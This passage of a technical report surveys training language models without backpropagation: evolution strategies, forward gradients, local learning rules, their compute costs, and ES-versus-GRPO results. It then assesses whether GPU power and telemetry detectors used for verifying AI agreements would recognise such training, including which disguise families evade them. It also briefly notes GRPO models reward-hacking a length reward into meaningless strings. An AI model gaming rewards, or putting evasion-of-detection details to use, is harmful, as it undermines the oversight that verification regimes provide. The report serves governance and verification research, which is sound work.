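The main practical benefit comes when different chips hold different blocks, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. With backpropagation, each chip must keep its intermediate values until an error signal returns from the later chips. With SOLO, each chip can run its local backward pass immediately and free the memory. For a 1.2-billion-weight model on eight GPUs, SOLO cut the memory for intermediate values by a factor of seven and allowed up to 1.44 times the throughput. Traffic between the blocks also halves because it flows only forward, as in inference.

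SOLO does not reduce the amount of backward computation, because each of its two blocks runs a full backward pass through its 12 layers. The auxiliary heads add 11% to 13% to the arithmetic, for a total of about 6.7 FLOP per weight per token. Yin and colleagues did not test more than four blocks, partly because of the computation the heads add. With eight blocks, the heads would nearly double the computation for the smallest model.

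### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next. The network fixes the input and the correct output and then adjusts the activity in between over many small steps, to reduce the total prediction error

E = ½ Σₗ ‖xₗ − f(Wₗxₗ₋₁)‖²

where xₗ is the activity of layer l and f is its nonlinear function. Once the activity settles, each layer changes its weights using its own prediction error and the activity of the layer below. Wu and colleagues note that this procedure can in principle recover the gradient from backpropagation. Some implementations leave out the settling steps to save computation, but the method then becomes another form of local supervised learning, with the same weaknesses.

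In equilibrium propagation, the network settles into a stable state twice, once freely and once with its output pushed slightly toward the right answer. Each weight's update depends on how the activity of the units it connects differs between the two states.

Qin and Huang describe both methods as matching backpropagation on shallow networks but needing more computation per training step because of the settling. On a GPU, each settling step of predictive coding needs one multiplication to compute the predictions and another to send the errors back one layer, for a total of 4 FLOP per weight. Twenty settling steps and a weight update would take about 82 FLOP per weight for each example, nearly 14 times as much as backpropagation. The chips would still do both kinds of multiplication found in a backward pass. A GPU has to calculate every settling step, although analog hardware might settle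 through its own physics.

### What remains visible

The methods also differ when a batch is split across several copies of the model. Each copy computes an update from its own examples. For most local rules, this update is a full set of gradients that no other copy can reconstruct without the same data, so the copies still need an all-reduce. Filipovich et al. and Yin et al. trained their language models with this kind of data parallelism.

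With forward gradients, workers can share random seeds and send only slopes, much as they send only scores in evolution strategies. This works only when the random directions are perturbations of the weights themselves. Ren and colleagues perturb layer outputs instead, so seeds and slopes are not enough: computing a weight update also requires the layer's inputs. In Qin and Huang's method, the output layer also has an ordinary gradient that the workers must combine.

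| Method | Backward computation that remains | Exchange between copies of the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward gradients over all weights | None, but derivatives roughly triple the arithmetic of the forward pass | Slopes only, with shared seeds | 16 million weights: perplexity 2,885, backpropagation 150 (Qin and Huang) |
| Forward-forward | Weight gradient in every layer | Full gradients | 124 million weights: perplexity 258, backpropagation 28 (Wu and colleagues) |
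| Local cross-entropy in every layer | Weight gradient and a short backward step in every layer | Full gradients | 124 million weights: perplexity 42, backpropagation 28 (Wu and colleagues) |
| Direct feedback alignment | Weight gradient in every layer; often a backward pass within blocks | Full gradients | Up to 509 million weights: worse at every compute budget (Filipovich and colleagues) |
| Blockwise training | Full backward pass within each block | Full gradients | 2 billion weights: perplexity 21.6, backpropagation 20.9 (Yin and colleagues) |
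| Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation | Repeated settling steps and a weight gradient | Full gradients | Matches backpropagation on shallow networks (Qin and Huang) |

None of these methods both works well at language-model scale and avoids leaving the usual traces of training. SOLO produces the best models, but its chip activity is also the most like ordinary training. A verifier watching the links between its pipeline stages would see no gradients flowing back, but the chips would still perform the backward computation, the all-reduce between model copies and the optimizer update.

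Forward gradients over all the weights remove both the backward pass and the all-reduce, but like evolution strategies, they scale poorly with the number of weights. They usually need more arithmetic per direction than evolution strategies do. They also need software that carries derivatives through the network, whereas evolution strategies can run on ordinary inference software.

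## Can an already trained model be improved without backpropagation?

An already trained model can be improved without backpropagation, at least if it has no more than 14 billion weights. Several groups have used evolution strategies (ES) to make existing language models much better at mathematics and puzzles. Their results are often close to those of reinforcement learning with backpropagation, and sometimes better.

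Post-training is easier to do without backpropagation than pretraining is, partly because fewer directions in weight space matter once a model has learned a great deal, so random errors in an update do less harm. The training signal also contains less information. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every position. In training for reasoning, the model writes an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, and a program checks only whether the final result is right, which provides at most one bit of information. Backpropagation can still calculate how each weight affected the probability of each token, but not which tokens led to the right result. Its gradient is therefore noisy too, which reduces its advantage over methods that use only the score.

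### The usual method, GRPO

Most of the experiments compare ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from 2024. The model generates a group of answers to the same question, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then calculates the answer's advantage,

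Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the group provides no signal.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to increase

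min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ)

averaged over all tokens. Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With ε = 0.2, there is nothing to gain from raising a good token's probability by more than 20% before generating new answers.

ES rescales rewards in much the same way, but across perturbed copies of the model instead of across answers from a single model. Each copy's score is its average reward on the same questions.

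GRPO already consists largely of generating answers. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* estimates that it uses 8 FLOP per weight per token: 2 for a forward pass through the model, 2 for a forward pass through a fixed reference copy used to limit how far the model drifts, and 4 for the backward pass. ES needs only 2. The count for GRPO is slightly low because implementations usually run the current model twice, once to generate the answer and once to prepare for the backward pass, which would bring the total to 10. The backward pass takes a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic because it can process a whole answer at once, while generation proceeds token by token and is often limited by memory bandwidth.

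### Thirty copies of a model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Xin Qiu and colleagues adjusted all the weights of seven language models with a population of only 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. They compared ES with five versions of reinforcement learning, including GRPO and an older method, PPO. The table gives accuracy in percent.

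| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning, worst to best version | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 to 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 13.9 to 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 to 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 52.8 to 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 to 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 to 47.8 | 51.6 |
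| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 to 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES had the highest score for every model, even though Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for every model and tuned reinforcement learning separately for each. But the reinforcement-learning scores varied widely between implementations. For the smallest model, one implementation of GRPO reached 0.3% and another 13.0%, so a better implementation might have changed the ranking.

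The results were closer in mathematics. Qiu and colleagues used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-weight model, on competition problems and compared it with three published models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 53.0% to between 76.6% and 80.6%, depending on which saved version they tested. The reinforcement-learning models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%.

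ES also improved models on puzzles they could hardly solve before. A 3-billion-weight model went from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, and a 14-billion-weight model went from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Neither result has a reinforcement-learning baseline.

In another experiment, a model with 7 billion weights received rewards only for short answers. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES reached similar rewards without the penalty and did not produce such strings. Qiu and colleagues suggest that flaws in the reward are harder to exploit with ES because many slightly altered versions of the model have to score well. They also point out that reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, which makes long answers more variable, while ES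 adds it only once per model.

### Larger populations with EGGROLL

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL, their fast version of ES, to train a 14-billion-weight RWKV-7 model on mathematics problems. After 12 hours on 32 GPUs, its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, and from 11% to 13% on HMMT, another competition. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2024 gain is from about four correct answers to nine.

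The paper has no GRPO result for this model, because the Adam optimizer needs too much memory for GRPO to be feasible on the researchers' hardware. For a 7-billion-weight model, both methods ran on 128 GPUs, and EGGROLL did better than GRPO on the competition problems. It is unclear how long these runs took, since the paper gives both 12 and 24 hours.

RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL unusually well because it needs little memory per answer. Sarkar and colleagues also trained an ordinary Transformer, Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, using a population of 2,048. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average that another group had reported for reinforcement learning with similar settings. Scores on individual tests differed, with EGGROLL ahead on MATH-500 (75.8% to 67.4%) and reinforcement learning ahead on Minerva Math (40.1% to 31.3%).

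EGGROLL can also train models in the compressed number formats that operators use for inference. When Sarkar and colleagues converted the weight matrices of a 7-billion-weight RWKV-7 model to 8-bit integers, the model could no longer solve any of the school mathematics problems in a test set. Using EGGROLL to train the compressed model to imitate the original restored part of this ability.

### One evaluation per direction

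EGGROLL normally evaluates a mirrored pair of copies for each random direction. Kaya and Hashemi replaced this with a method called LOO-ROLL, which tests each direction once and compares the score with the average of all the other copies:

ĝ = (1/Nσ) Σᵢ Eᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄₋ᵢ)

Here Eᵢ is the perturbation of copy i, Fᵢ is its score, and F̄₋ᵢ is the average score of the other copies. If four copies score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the last score is 0.4 above the average of the others, so that copy's perturbation gets a weight of 0.4. Subtracting this average does not bias the estimate, because the other copies' scores do not depend on Eᵢ. LOO-ROLL can test twice as many directions with the same number of evaluations. In Kaya and Hashemi's measurements, this cut the squared error of the update by about half.

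Given equal time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and significantly worse in none. The models tested had 0.6 to 14 billion weights. After about 29 hours on two GPUs, the 14-billion-weight model scored 52.8% on MATH-500 with LOO-ROLL and 44.7% with EGGROLL. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 79.1% with LOO-ROLL and 71.2% with EGGROLL.

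LOO-ROLL's advantage almost disappeared when both methods used the same number of evaluations. Thirteen of the fourteen differences were not significant, and the other was 0.6 percentage points. In that comparison, LOO-ROLL's efficiency let it try more directions per update. In the comparison at equal time, it let LOO-ROLL make more updates, an average of 523 in the 14-billion-weight MATH-500 runs, compared with 200 for EGGROLL. More accurate updates evidently helped much less than more frequent ones, which fits Dailey and colleagues' finding that increasing the population stops helping once it is big enough.

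*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* offers another reason to drop the paired tests. Pairing helps when both copies process the same fixed text, because the effects they share cancel out. When each copy writes its own answer, a difference in an early token can make the two answers diverge, and much less cancels. In that study's GSM8K run, paired tests gave no advantage.

Paired tests remain useful for tasks with an ordinary loss. Chaubard and colleagues applied 1.5-SPSA, their method that also measures curvature, to a model with 13 billion weights on SST-2, a task that involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model reached 94.5% accuracy in 70 steps and 179,000 forward passes, compared with 91.4% for MeZO in about 200,000 passes. The reported lead over backpropagation is 2.5 points in the paper's text and 3.1 in its abstract. The group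 also trained a 30-billion-weight model this way. SST-2 is much easier than writing out a solution to a mathematics problem, so this is weak evidence about harder tasks.

### Equal data, equal arithmetic and equal time

Comparisons of ES and GRPO disagree, and much of the disagreement depends on what the researchers held equal.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO using the same 200 training examples, batch size and number of generated answers. GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered two small models and four tasks. The paper describes ES as within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO, but on Countdown with the Llama model ES was 22 points behind. The paper used Qiu and colleagues' ES code, so its Countdown result probably differs from theirs because of the GRPO implementation, the settings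 or the way accuracy was measured.

Comparing ES and GRPO on an equal number of answers favours GRPO, which does about four times as much arithmetic per answer. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* corrected for this by giving ES 32 perturbed copies for every 8 answers that GRPO generated. GRPO still improved accuracy more when each model had only one attempt at a question. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 78.1% with GRPO and to 73.2% with ES. A 7-billion-weight model's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.0% with ES.

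ES did better than GRPO when the models had many attempts. The study measured pass@32, the share of questions for which at least one of 32 answers is correct. GRPO often lowered pass@32 below the original model's, whereas ES usually raised it. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on a few ways of solving a problem, which makes the first answer more reliable but leaves fewer alternatives. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which compared ES with leading reinforcement-learning models in the same way, also found an advantage for ES over many attempts.

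Sarkar and colleagues found that EGGROLL did better even on accuracy when hardware and time were equal. The table gives examples of all three kinds of comparison, with scores in percent.

| Held equal | Model and test | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and number of answers (Abdi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights; GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Data and number of answers (Abdi and colleagues) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion; Countdown | 15.2 | 37.6 |
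| FLOP (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion; four mathematics tests, one attempt | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| FLOP (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*) | Same model and tests, 32 attempts | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| GPU and time (Sarkar and colleagues) | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion; Countdown | 35 | 23 |

Memory explains much of EGGROLL's lead over GRPO when both train for the same time. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on GSM8K with eight GPUs, EGGROLL could generate 8,192 answers at once and made 260 updates. GRPO could fit only 256 answers in memory and made 340 updates. If each update used one such batch, EGGROLL generated about 24 times as many answers and did about six times as much arithmetic in the same time, so GRPO evidently left the chips partly idle. GRPO could run more efficiently with enough GPUs to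 spread out the optimizer's memory, so EGGROLL's lead would probably shrink on a large cluster.

ES therefore learns less from each answer but can generate more answers on limited hardware. Its better results in the same amount of time do not mean that it needs less computation.

### Forgetting

Training on a new task can make a model worse at others. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. With ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

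They attribute the difference to the size and spread of the weight changes. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES altered most of them. ES updates point mostly at right angles to the gradient, and *Hyper-ES* describes how these useless movements accumulate as a random walk. With a fixed step size, the distance from the original model grows roughly with the square root of the number of updates, even if the model has stopped improving.

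*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* argues that this drift need not cause forgetting. In its experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but most of the movement had little effect. Resetting the many small changes to zero preserved most of the improvement on the trained task. For three models trained on GSM8K, average pass@32 on five other tasks rose with ES and fell with GRPO. However, ES lowered the single-attempt accuracy of the largest model, which has 7 billion weights, by about half a point on those tasks.

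The study attributes Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting on their 200 training examples. That is plausible, but the training tasks also differed. According to the same study, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that the effect of ES on other abilities varied with the test and the length of training. An operator could limit the damage by stopping early and testing the model on other tasks, so forgetting makes ES less convenient but does not rule it out.

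### Sensitivity to rewards and settings

ES can learn from a reward only if the reward differs between copies. If the reward counts correct answers and two copies each solve 12 of 20 questions, comparing them gives no information about how to change the weights, even if one copy's reasoning was much better. Cho and Han derived how often such ties occur from the model's accuracy, the number of questions and how strongly the two copies' results are correlated. A continuous measure such as the ordinary loss rarely produces ties, which helps explain why MeZO can work with a single direction per step.

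Rescaling causes another problem in very small populations. Rescaling two unequal scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 always turns them into 1 and −1, whether they differed by one question or by ten. Small accidental differences have as much influence as large ones, which helps explain why Cho and Han's runs with two copies worked only without rescaling. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that rescaling can help with larger populations.

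The size of the perturbations matters even more. When Kaya and Hashemi made them four times as large as usual, the average reward for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights fell by 70% to 100%. It is unclear whether settings that work for these models would work for much larger ones. The largest model that any of these groups trained on rewards for reasoning has 14 billion weights, so there is no direct evidence about frontier models.

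### Changing the prompt or merging models

Some methods improve a system without computing updates from gradients, and some of these leave the weights unchanged. GEPA has a language model read records of its own failed and successful attempts and rewrite its instructions, then keeps the versions that work best. Training-Free GRPO compares groups of answers as GRPO does, but writes down the lessons as text and adds them to later prompts. Both consist entirely of inference, although the operator must supply the improved text each time the model runs. Evolutionary model merging changes the weights by searching for good ways to combine already trained models. Such a search can still depend on backpropagation. *Hyper-ES* first does up to ten GRPO runs of seven steps each, then searches for the best mixture of their results. For a model with half a billion weights, this reduces the search to 960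 numbers. The mixture did up to 1% better than ordinary GRPO, with 10% fewer gradient updates.

### Starting from an open-weight model

All these methods require a model that has already learned most of what it needs. ES can make existing abilities more reliable, but there is less evidence that it adds broad new ones. In the mathematics experiment with the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model, ES raised single-attempt accuracy from 47.7% to 49.9% and pass@32 from 77.4% to 78.9%. The gains on Sudoku and Countdown were much larger, but those are narrow tasks.

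But an operator could download such a model instead of pretraining it. Anyone can download the weights of every model in these experiments, including the Qwen, Llama and RWKV models, and developers have released the weights of far larger models. A rule that restricts only pretraining would therefore not stop an operator from improving a downloaded model without backpropagation.

A rule that applies only to large amounts of computation might not cover it either. Sarkar and colleagues' 14-billion-weight run took 384 GPU-hours. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second assumed in the earlier examples, that is about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of what it takes to pretrain the 8-billion-weight model. But an operator could also run GRPO at a similar scale and stay far below a threshold meant for pretraining, so they would not need to avoid backpropagation to escape the rule.

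ES matters more under an agreement that permits inference but restricts post-training as well as pretraining. An operator could download a model and train it with ES on chips that mostly generate answers, as in ordinary inference. ES already works well enough for post-training, though not for pretraining, that it matters whether a detector would notice the remaining differences from inference.

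## What would it cost at the scale of the largest models?

With today's methods, pretraining a frontier model without backpropagation would take at least hundreds of thousands of chip-years, and possibly far more than anyone could supply. Nobody has tried it, so the figures below are estimates based on results from models thousands of times smaller. Post-training needs a separate estimate because doing it without backpropagation may take only a little more compute.

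### A rough estimate

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this total includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the largest Claude models may have used more.

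At 6 FLOP per weight per token, a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can train a model with 100 billion weights on about 83 trillion tokens. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, the run takes about 4,000 chip-years, or three months on 16,000 chips. In the 50,000-GPU job that Jensen and colleagues describe, each GPU draws 700 watts while computing. If each chip here draws the same, the run uses about 24 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling.

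The lowest penalty considered here, the factor of 180 in GPU time from EGGROLL's pretraining experiment, raises the total to about 710,000 chip-years and 4.4 terawatt-hours. Finishing within a year would take 710,000 chips and 500 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. This would be extremely expensive but physically possible.

The method needs the most extra computation if the number of forward passes has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. The operator then needs 100 billion forward passes for each pair of forward and backward passes in an ordinary run. A forward pass takes a third of the computation of the pair, so the whole run takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ times as much computation as an ordinary one. Finishing it within a year would take about half as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which rules the method out.

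The real penalty may lie between these two, because the number of directions that matter for the loss can be much smaller than the number of weights. If this number, called the effective dimension, is r, the same reasoning gives a factor of roughly r/3, so an effective dimension of 540 would give a factor of roughly 180. Nobody has measured the effective dimension for a large model during pretraining, so the two middle values in the table are only illustrations.

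| Basis for the penalty | Factor | Chip-years | Power needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | 1 | 4,000 | 2.8 megawatts |
| GPU time for a model with 4.9 million weights | 180 | 710,000 | 500 megawatts |
| Effective dimension of 10,000 | 3,300 | 13 million | 9 gigawatts |
| Effective dimension of 1 million | 330,000 | 1.3 billion | 920 gigawatts |
| All 100 billion weights matter | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 92 million gigawatts |

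The factor of 180 may not hold for the largest models either. A model with 100 billion weights is about 20,000 times as large as the one in the experiment, and if the population had to grow in proportion, the factor would be 3.7 million. The experiment's ratio was about 22,000 when measured in operations instead of GPU time, and applying that ratio to a frontier run would give 87 million chip-years.

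Some of the errors instead make the penalty look too large. EGGROLL's model beat its baseline, so a smaller population would have been enough to match it. One of Chaubard and colleagues' small models needed only a little over 20 times as much GPU time as backpropagation. But all these measurements come from models with fewer than 10 million weights, so they give little idea of how the penalty changes as models grow another 10,000 times larger.

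### The penalty as a delay

Training methods improve every year, so a method that needs more computation can also be thought of as one that arrives later. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of this improvement by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

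C = k log F + b

where b stands for the quality of the training recipe, including the data. Three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

At that rate, making up a 180-fold penalty takes log 180 / log 6, or about 2.9 years. If the improvements carry over to training without backpropagation, an operator with just enough chips for one ordinary frontier run could use it to match today's frontier models in about three years. By then, developers who use backpropagation would have moved further ahead.

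The same formula gives the difference in capability between two runs with equal computation. A 180-fold penalty lowers the score by 0.168 × log 180, or 0.87 units, which is about the difference between GPT-5 (2.65) and GPT-4o (1.77). The frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year because developers have both increased their computation and improved their recipes. An operator with this penalty whose computation grew as fast as theirs would stay about 1.6 years behind.

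These delays are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for the yearly factor, which is wide mostly because estimates of k differ between the Llama families. At 50, the delay is 1.3 years, and at 1 the operator never catches up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of 3, which gives a delay of 4.7 years. It also estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year. Including this growth shortens the delay to 3.8 years for an operator with a fixed budget.

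The improvements also probably wouldn't all carry over. Better training data should help with any method, but better optimizers may not if they depend on accurate gradients. Developers have also chosen today's network designs partly because backpropagation trains them well. If the yearly factor were the square root of six, about 2.4, the delay would double to 5.8 years.

The calculation gives 13.5 years for the highest penalty, but this figure means very little because it assumes that sixfold gains continue throughout and are equally large at every scale of computation. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test the second assumption.

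### Could better algorithms reduce the penalty?

In a position paper, Liu and colleagues argue that zeroth-order optimization is "underexplored, not underpowered". They accept that its estimates get noisier as the number of weights grows, but they blame much of the problem on the habit of perturbing every weight independently. They recommend searching in a subspace, a much smaller set of directions. If P is a matrix whose r perpendicular columns, each of length 1, span the subspace, and u is a list of r random numbers, the perturbation is

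z = Pu

The noise then depends on r instead of the full number of weights, d. However, the average update is PPᵀ∇L, the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, and the rest is lost. A randomly chosen subspace contains on average only r/d of the gradient's squared length. With a million directions out of 100 billion, that is one part in 100,000.

A subspace therefore helps only if it contains most of the gradient and the operator can find it without a backward pass. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that gradients in deep networks often have low rank. But when Allaire, Le Digabel and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Small, they found that the useful information was spread across many directions.

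Another proposal in the position paper is to train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn noisy estimates into accurate gradients. The model would have to learn from examples of accurate gradients, and the practical way to obtain those for a large network is backpropagation. The paper's recommendations also include hybrid methods that use some exact gradients, but these keep the backward pass. According to the paper, quantum computers could in theory estimate gradients exponentially faster, but the operator would have to evaluate the whole network on one, and no existing machine comes close to being able to do that.

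Existing results may exaggerate how well these methods work. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 2 billion weights using four zeroth-order methods, with and without prompts that make the task resemble pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning does not need these prompts, but most of the four methods lost a lot of accuracy without them. This suggests that the methods depend heavily on what the model has already learned, and a model at the start of pretraining has learned nothing.

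The word "underexplored" is fair for pretraining. The position paper lists ten recent conference papers, of which only four deal with training from scratch, and it says that such work has mostly used small networks. An unexpected advance is therefore possible, and AI systems that do research could bring one sooner. But the known lower bounds apply to any method that has no advance information about which directions matter, so a more sophisticated way of averaging random directions will not be enough.

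### Networks designed for the method

Developers could also change the network to suit the training method. Chaubard and colleagues did this with their independent experts, whose estimates don't get noisier as developers add more experts. Experts of 4.2 million weights each worked best for their 8.4-million-weight model. At that size, a model with 100 billion weights would consist of about 24,000 separate networks.

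Adding experts brought only modest gains in the experiments. Going from one expert of 33,000 weights to 256 of them lowered the validation loss from 1.84 to 1.72 nats per byte after about 184 hours of training. With the total size held at about 8.4 million weights, 256 experts reached a test loss of 1.68 and eight reached 1.71, but the 256 took 60 times as much computation to train.

Splitting the model did make better use of a large number of chips when time was short, but it does not reduce the computation needed for training. After about 17 hours, 256 experts had a validation loss of 1.94 and had used 4,300 GPU-hours, while two experts had a loss of 1.99 and had used 35. The 256-expert model is also cheaper to run, as it generated output nine times as fast as the eight-expert model.

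### Cheaper arithmetic and inference chips

Evolution strategies can train networks with fast 8-bit integer arithmetic, but the factor of 180 already includes this advantage. An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as the 16-bit operations common in training, and at sixfold yearly progress, a doubling takes about five months. Backpropagation can also use 8-bit numbers. Sarkar and colleagues cite work that trained language models this way on trillions of tokens, though they note that it takes special care.

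They also credit Andreas Kirsch with finding that their integer model's loss follows a log-linear trend in the number of 8-bit operations. If the trend continued, more computation would keep lowering the loss, but each further reduction of the same size would require multiplying the computation by the same factor.

Forward-only training could also run on chips that are unsuitable for backpropagation. Liu and colleagues suggest using older or low-power GPUs. Ma and colleagues measured a peak of 8.5 gigabytes for forward passes through a model with 1.5 billion weights, which fits on an inference card with 24 gigabytes. Ordinary training of the same model took about eight times as much memory. But a model with 100 billion weights occupies 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a single copy would need at least nine such cards with fast links between them. To cancel even the lowest penalty,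 a chip would also have to do 180 times as much useful work per dollar as the chips developers now use for training.

### Idle chips and scattered sites

Much of the world's inference hardware is idle for part of the day. Ma and colleagues cite a report by the company Cast AI that found an average GPU utilization of 5% across tens of thousands of cloud clusters between January 2025 and April 2026. Fully using such a cluster would give its owner 20 times as much computation, a ninth of what a 180-fold penalty requires. The average is also a poor guide to the busiest companies, whose chips may be idle much less often.

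ZO-Curv, the method Ma and colleagues designed for idle inference chips, still needs a machine that runs backpropagation. It also needs fast connections, because each round sends the whole model to the inference chips and returns one number per weight. For 100 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes in each direction. The researchers assumed that transfers within one cloud would not take up most of the time, and they simulated the idle chips on a single machine with eight GPUs.

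Sites running pure evolution strategies can exchange scores alone, so an operator could spread a run over sites with slow connections, as long as each site could hold a full copy of the model. This saves on network equipment, but the sites must still supply all the extra computation. Backpropagation can also work over slow connections. Chaubard and colleagues mention DiLoCo, a 2023 method in which each site makes many ordinary updates before exchanging anything with the others. An operator with scattered chips would usually do better with a method like that, unless the goal was specifically to avoid the backward pass.

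### Post-training

Training without backpropagation probably requires far less extra computation when the model has already learned a great deal, since evolution strategies came close to GRPO with the same amount of computation. No experiment has measured how much more computation evolution strategies need to reach the same score as GRPO on a large model.

If post-training makes up a tenth of the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it takes about 400 chip-years. A fourfold penalty, equivalent to about nine months of progress, would raise that to 1,600 chip-years. A tenfold penalty would raise it to 4,000 chip-years, the same as the whole ordinary run. A company that can train a frontier model could afford either.

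Smaller projects would need very little compute. EGGROLL's mathematics run on a 14-billion-weight model took 384 GPU-hours. With the same number of updates and answers, a model with 100 billion weights would take about 2,700 GPU-hours, or a third of a chip-year. This assumes that the population doesn't have to grow with the model, including at sizes beyond those tested so far.

Post-training can also contribute more to a model's abilities than its share of the computation suggests. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

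## Would today's hardware detectors recognise such training?

It is unclear whether today's detectors would recognise training without backpropagation, because nobody has published a test. They recognise ordinary training very reliably, and usually still do when the operator tries to disguise it. But their best clues come from the backward pass, the exchange of gradients and the optimizer update. Evolution strategies (ES) and similar forward-only methods have no backward pass, exchange no gradients and update the weights differently. A detector that looks for signs of training would therefore probably be worse at recognising these methods. A detector that looks for any undeclared work has a better chance, unless the declared work includes inference that closely resembles the training.

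### Nine readings from the GPU

Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on the widest range of hardware. They made 1,404 recordings on nine models of Nvidia GPU, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 show training, 352 inference and 185 other work, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing.

Their software cuts the nine readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features of each window, including its average power, how much the power varies and how regularly it repeats. A random forest then classifies the window by combining the votes of 400 decision trees. Across the whole collection, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and misclassified 3.1% of the others as training.

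In a harder test, Rahman and Tajdari sorted the disguises into 20 families and left each family out of the classifier's training data in turn. The average detection rate was 92.2%. It was only 43% for the hardest family, which the testers designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and at least 99.6% for each of the four families that spread training over several GPUs.

The multi-GPU result matters most for large models, which don't fit on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result partly to the way GPUs exchange data during the forward and backward steps. But their largest machines had eight GPUs, and in all four families the GPUs exchanged gradients. Copies of a model trained with ES don't exchange gradients, so the 99.6% figure may not apply to them.

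### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single H200 with a current probe that the operator does not control. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. They made another 680 recordings of disguised training. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was still 95% with about 38,000 samples a second instead of the probe's ten million.

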